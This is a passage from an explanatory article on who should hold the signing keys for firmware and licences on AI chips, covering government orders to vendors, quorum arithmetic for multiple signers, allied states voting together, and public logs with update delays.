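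A vendor can make its signing key harder to copy by keeping it in a device that never reveals it, but an intruder might still get the device to sign a malicious file. Petrie also warns that an employee could introduce a backdoor or produce modified firmware. Requiring several people to approve each signature would help against a single dishonest employee, but less against an order from the company's management or a government.

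### What governments can order

In the best-known American attempt to compel a signature, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The phone accepted only software that Apple had signed, so Apple would have had to write and sign a version with weaker protection against password guessing. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

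Apple challenged the order, and the government dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone. A magistrate judge in New York had refused to order Apple to help unlock a different iPhone, ruling that the Act did not give him that power. Neither case produced an appeals court ruling, so they don't settle whether a court could force Nvidia to sign firmware. Congress could pass a law requiring it. Export officials could act less directly, by making a firmware change a condition of the licences Nvidia needs for foreign sales.

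Chinese law is broader, at least on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. It does not mention signing keys, and lawyers have disagreed about how far the duty extends. Since September 2021, another rule has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If this rule applied to an AI chip, the government could know about a faulty signature check months before most owners had a fix.

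Foreign customers have reason to worry about both systems because they may not be able to see or challenge an order. Suspicion can also persist without proof, as in the dispute over Nvidia's H20. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

Designers can limit the damage from some orders by making a signature valid for only one device. The order to Apple concerned a single phone, and Petrie's licences each name a single chip. This works for licences and targeted repairs, but an ordinary firmware release has to work on every chip of its kind, so a vendor forced to sign a malicious release could put all of them at risk.

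### Choosing the signers

Petrie and colleagues leave open who should control the rules on a chip. The options range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number of signers who must agree). An owner with sole control could remove any rule meant to bind them, so a governance feature needs at least one other signer.

| Who must sign | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | It knows the chip and can repair it quickly | One theft, mistake or government order can affect every chip |
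| A government | It has less commercial interest in a lenient rule | Foreign owners must trust it, and it may not understand the vendor's code |
| The vendor and a government | Neither can change the rule alone | Either can block an urgent repair |
| A quorum of states | No single state controls the chips | Agreement may be slow, and some states may act together against others |

Requiring both the vendor and its government to sign each update protects well against theft, because a thief would need two keys. The government may also catch mistakes if it tests each release. The requirement does much less to reassure foreign customers, because a government that can compel the vendor effectively controls both signatures. Requiring a second government's signature would reassure them more, especially if the two governments were rivals.

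### The arithmetic of five signers

Suppose five independent parties hold keys. Each has a 5% chance in a given year that an attacker compromises its key, and a 20% chance of refusing to sign a given update. If an update needs three signatures, an attacker needs at least three keys. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keys are compromised. An update fails if at least three parties refuse to sign. The same calculation, with 20% in place of 5%, gives about a 6% chance of that. The table shows how both chances change with the number of signatures required.

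| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker has enough keys | Chance that refusals block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

A single signer would have a 5% chance of compromise and a 20% chance of refusing. Requiring three of five signatures lowers both risks, while requiring all five almost eliminates the risk from stolen keys but blocks two updates in three. Under the three-of-five rule, each update still has a 6% chance of failing. If chips need a new release every three months, the chance that at least one of the year's four releases fails is about 21%.

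A blocked update is especially harmful if it would have fixed a security flaw or if chips stop working when their firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie's lower signature threshold for extending an existing release would at least keep the chips running. In this example, an extension that needed two signatures would fail only 0.7% of the time.

Licences to operate chips may need an even lower threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that a chip could be disabled only if every state refused to license it. This would protect owners from arbitrary shutdowns. With five states, the chance that all refuse is only 0.03%, but there is a 23% chance that an attacker has at least one key and can use it to license smuggled chips.

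The signers also need a rule for changing their own membership. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who approves later updates and how many votes those updates need. If three signatures were enough to change the membership, three of the five parties could remove the other two. Changes to the list of signers should therefore require more signatures than ordinary updates, perhaps all five.

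### States that act together

These calculations assume that the signers are independent, but states are not. Allies share intelligence, buy security equipment from the same suppliers and often take the same side in a dispute. A spy agency that breaks into one government may learn how to break into another. If one state refuses an update for political reasons, its allies may refuse it too.

Suppose three of the five signers belong to an alliance that always votes together, and a single breach would expose all three of their keys. The three-of-five rule then has a 5% chance of compromise and a 20% chance of a blocked update, the same as a single signer. A four-of-five rule would also require a signature from at least one state outside the alliance, which would lower the chance of compromise to about 0.5% but raise the chance of a blocked update to about 23%.

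Shared equipment could be an even bigger problem. If all five states kept their keys in the same type of device, and there was a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed them all, the chance of compromise would be at least 1% even if every state had to sign. Without the shared flaw, it was about 1 in 3.2 million. Using devices from different makers would reduce this risk. But all five states would still be signing the same firmware, probably written by one vendor, so they could all approve the same hidden mistake.

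Alliances can also abuse a voting system without stealing anything. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a majority slows the type of chip or AI model that a particular state mainly uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. A state can prevent this if it has enough votes to block an update. If states share 100 votes and an update needs 67, a state needs 34 to block it. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives 33, but the other states could then still reach 67.) They expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. Smaller states might share one, and large companies might even have enough influence to negotiate for votes.

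A state that has secretly broken the controls on its own chips could use a veto over updates to block the repair and remain the only state free of the rules. If chips stop working without new firmware, it could also disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign anything. Letting a majority extend existing firmware removes some of this power, but with only three signers, any two could still withhold an extension and make demands of the third.

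Vetoes also affect how strict the rules can be. If every state must approve a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks decides whether it passes. Aarne and Petrie accept this as a cost of preventing abuse. They also mention the opposite view, that any major state should be able to stop AI development because its consequences could be global. That would require chips that stop when the signers disagree, which most owners would want to avoid.

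### Public logs and delays

A public log of signed updates could make abuse harder to hide. Websites already use a similar system, called Certificate Transparency. Major browsers reject a website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that the issuer submitted it to public logs. A chip could likewise reject an update that came without proof that it was logged.

The proof can be small. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, which the log's operator signs. Proving that an update is among about a million entries takes 20 intermediate fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. An offline chip could check the proof, because it can arrive with the update. However, the operator's key would also need protection, and outsiders would have to compare their copies of the log to check that the operator was showing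 everyone the same one.

A log would help with a problem that Petrie and Aarne raise. A signature proves that a signer approved an update, but proving that the signer approved no others would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signer's key. This proof matters less if chips require a log entry for each update, because an update signed in secret would not work on them.

Secret signatures are especially dangerous when a few signers can extend the life of old firmware. After all the states approve a stricter release, a small group could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in its own data centres. Attestation would reveal this on declared chips, but a state could keep other chips undeclared by claiming they were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting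 releases, but they leave the details to future research. A public log would expose the extension more simply, though enough signers could still approve one openly.

A delay would give people time to act on what they find in the log. Suppose chips accepted an update only after it had been in the log for 14 days. If a government forced a vendor to sign a malicious release, customers could disconnect their machines and the other signers could cancel the update. The chip would need a trustworthy clock and some way to learn of the cancellation.

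But a delay between publishing an update in a public log and installing it would also hold back genuine fixes, and attackers can compare a fix with the old firmware to find the flaw. AMD and Google were able to keep a flaw confidential for 48 days while customers installed the fix. With a public log, attackers could start looking for the flaw on the first day. The log could initially contain only the fix's fingerprint, but then outsiders couldn't inspect the code during the delay.

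Emergency updates could require more signatures. Three of the five signers could approve an ordinary update, which would take effect after 14 days, while four could approve one that took effect immediately. If the signers are independent, an attacker would have only a 0.003% chance of holding enough keys to approve an immediate update. Refusals would block immediate updates 26% of the time, but in most of those cases three signers would still agree and the repair would take effect after 14 days.

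### The holder of a hardwired key

Even if a licence check is hardwired, with the public key in mask ROM, someone still has to hold the matching private key and issue licences. That holder can favour one customer, refuse another or obey a government's order, just as the signer of a firmware update can.

Someone who controls a chip's firmware might be able to change how it handles data, add a new restriction or remove every rule, while the key to Petrie's off-switch only lets its holder grant or withhold permission to run. An intelligence agency could use that key to shut down a rival's data centre by refusing licences, but not to copy the rival's AI models. This is an advantage for foreign owners, provided that the rest of the chip's firmware does not allow such copying or changes either. On a chip like Nvidia's, the vendor's firmware key would still exist alongside the licence key.

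Recovery from a theft is harder, however, because nobody can replace the public key in the chips. Splitting signing among several holders would make a theft less likely, but if the ROM contained a separate public key for each holder, the list of holders would be fixed too. Suppose the ROM contained five keys and each licence needed three signatures. If one holder lost its private key, the chance that refusals blocked a licence would rise from 6% to 18%. If two holders lost theirs, it would rise to 49%.

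The holders could instead split one private key into five shares, any three of which could produce a signature. They could then replace a lost share or admit a new member without changing the public key in the chip. But any three people who had kept shares from the same original set could still sign licences together, even if all three had since left the group, so the remaining holders would have to trust former members to destroy their old shares.
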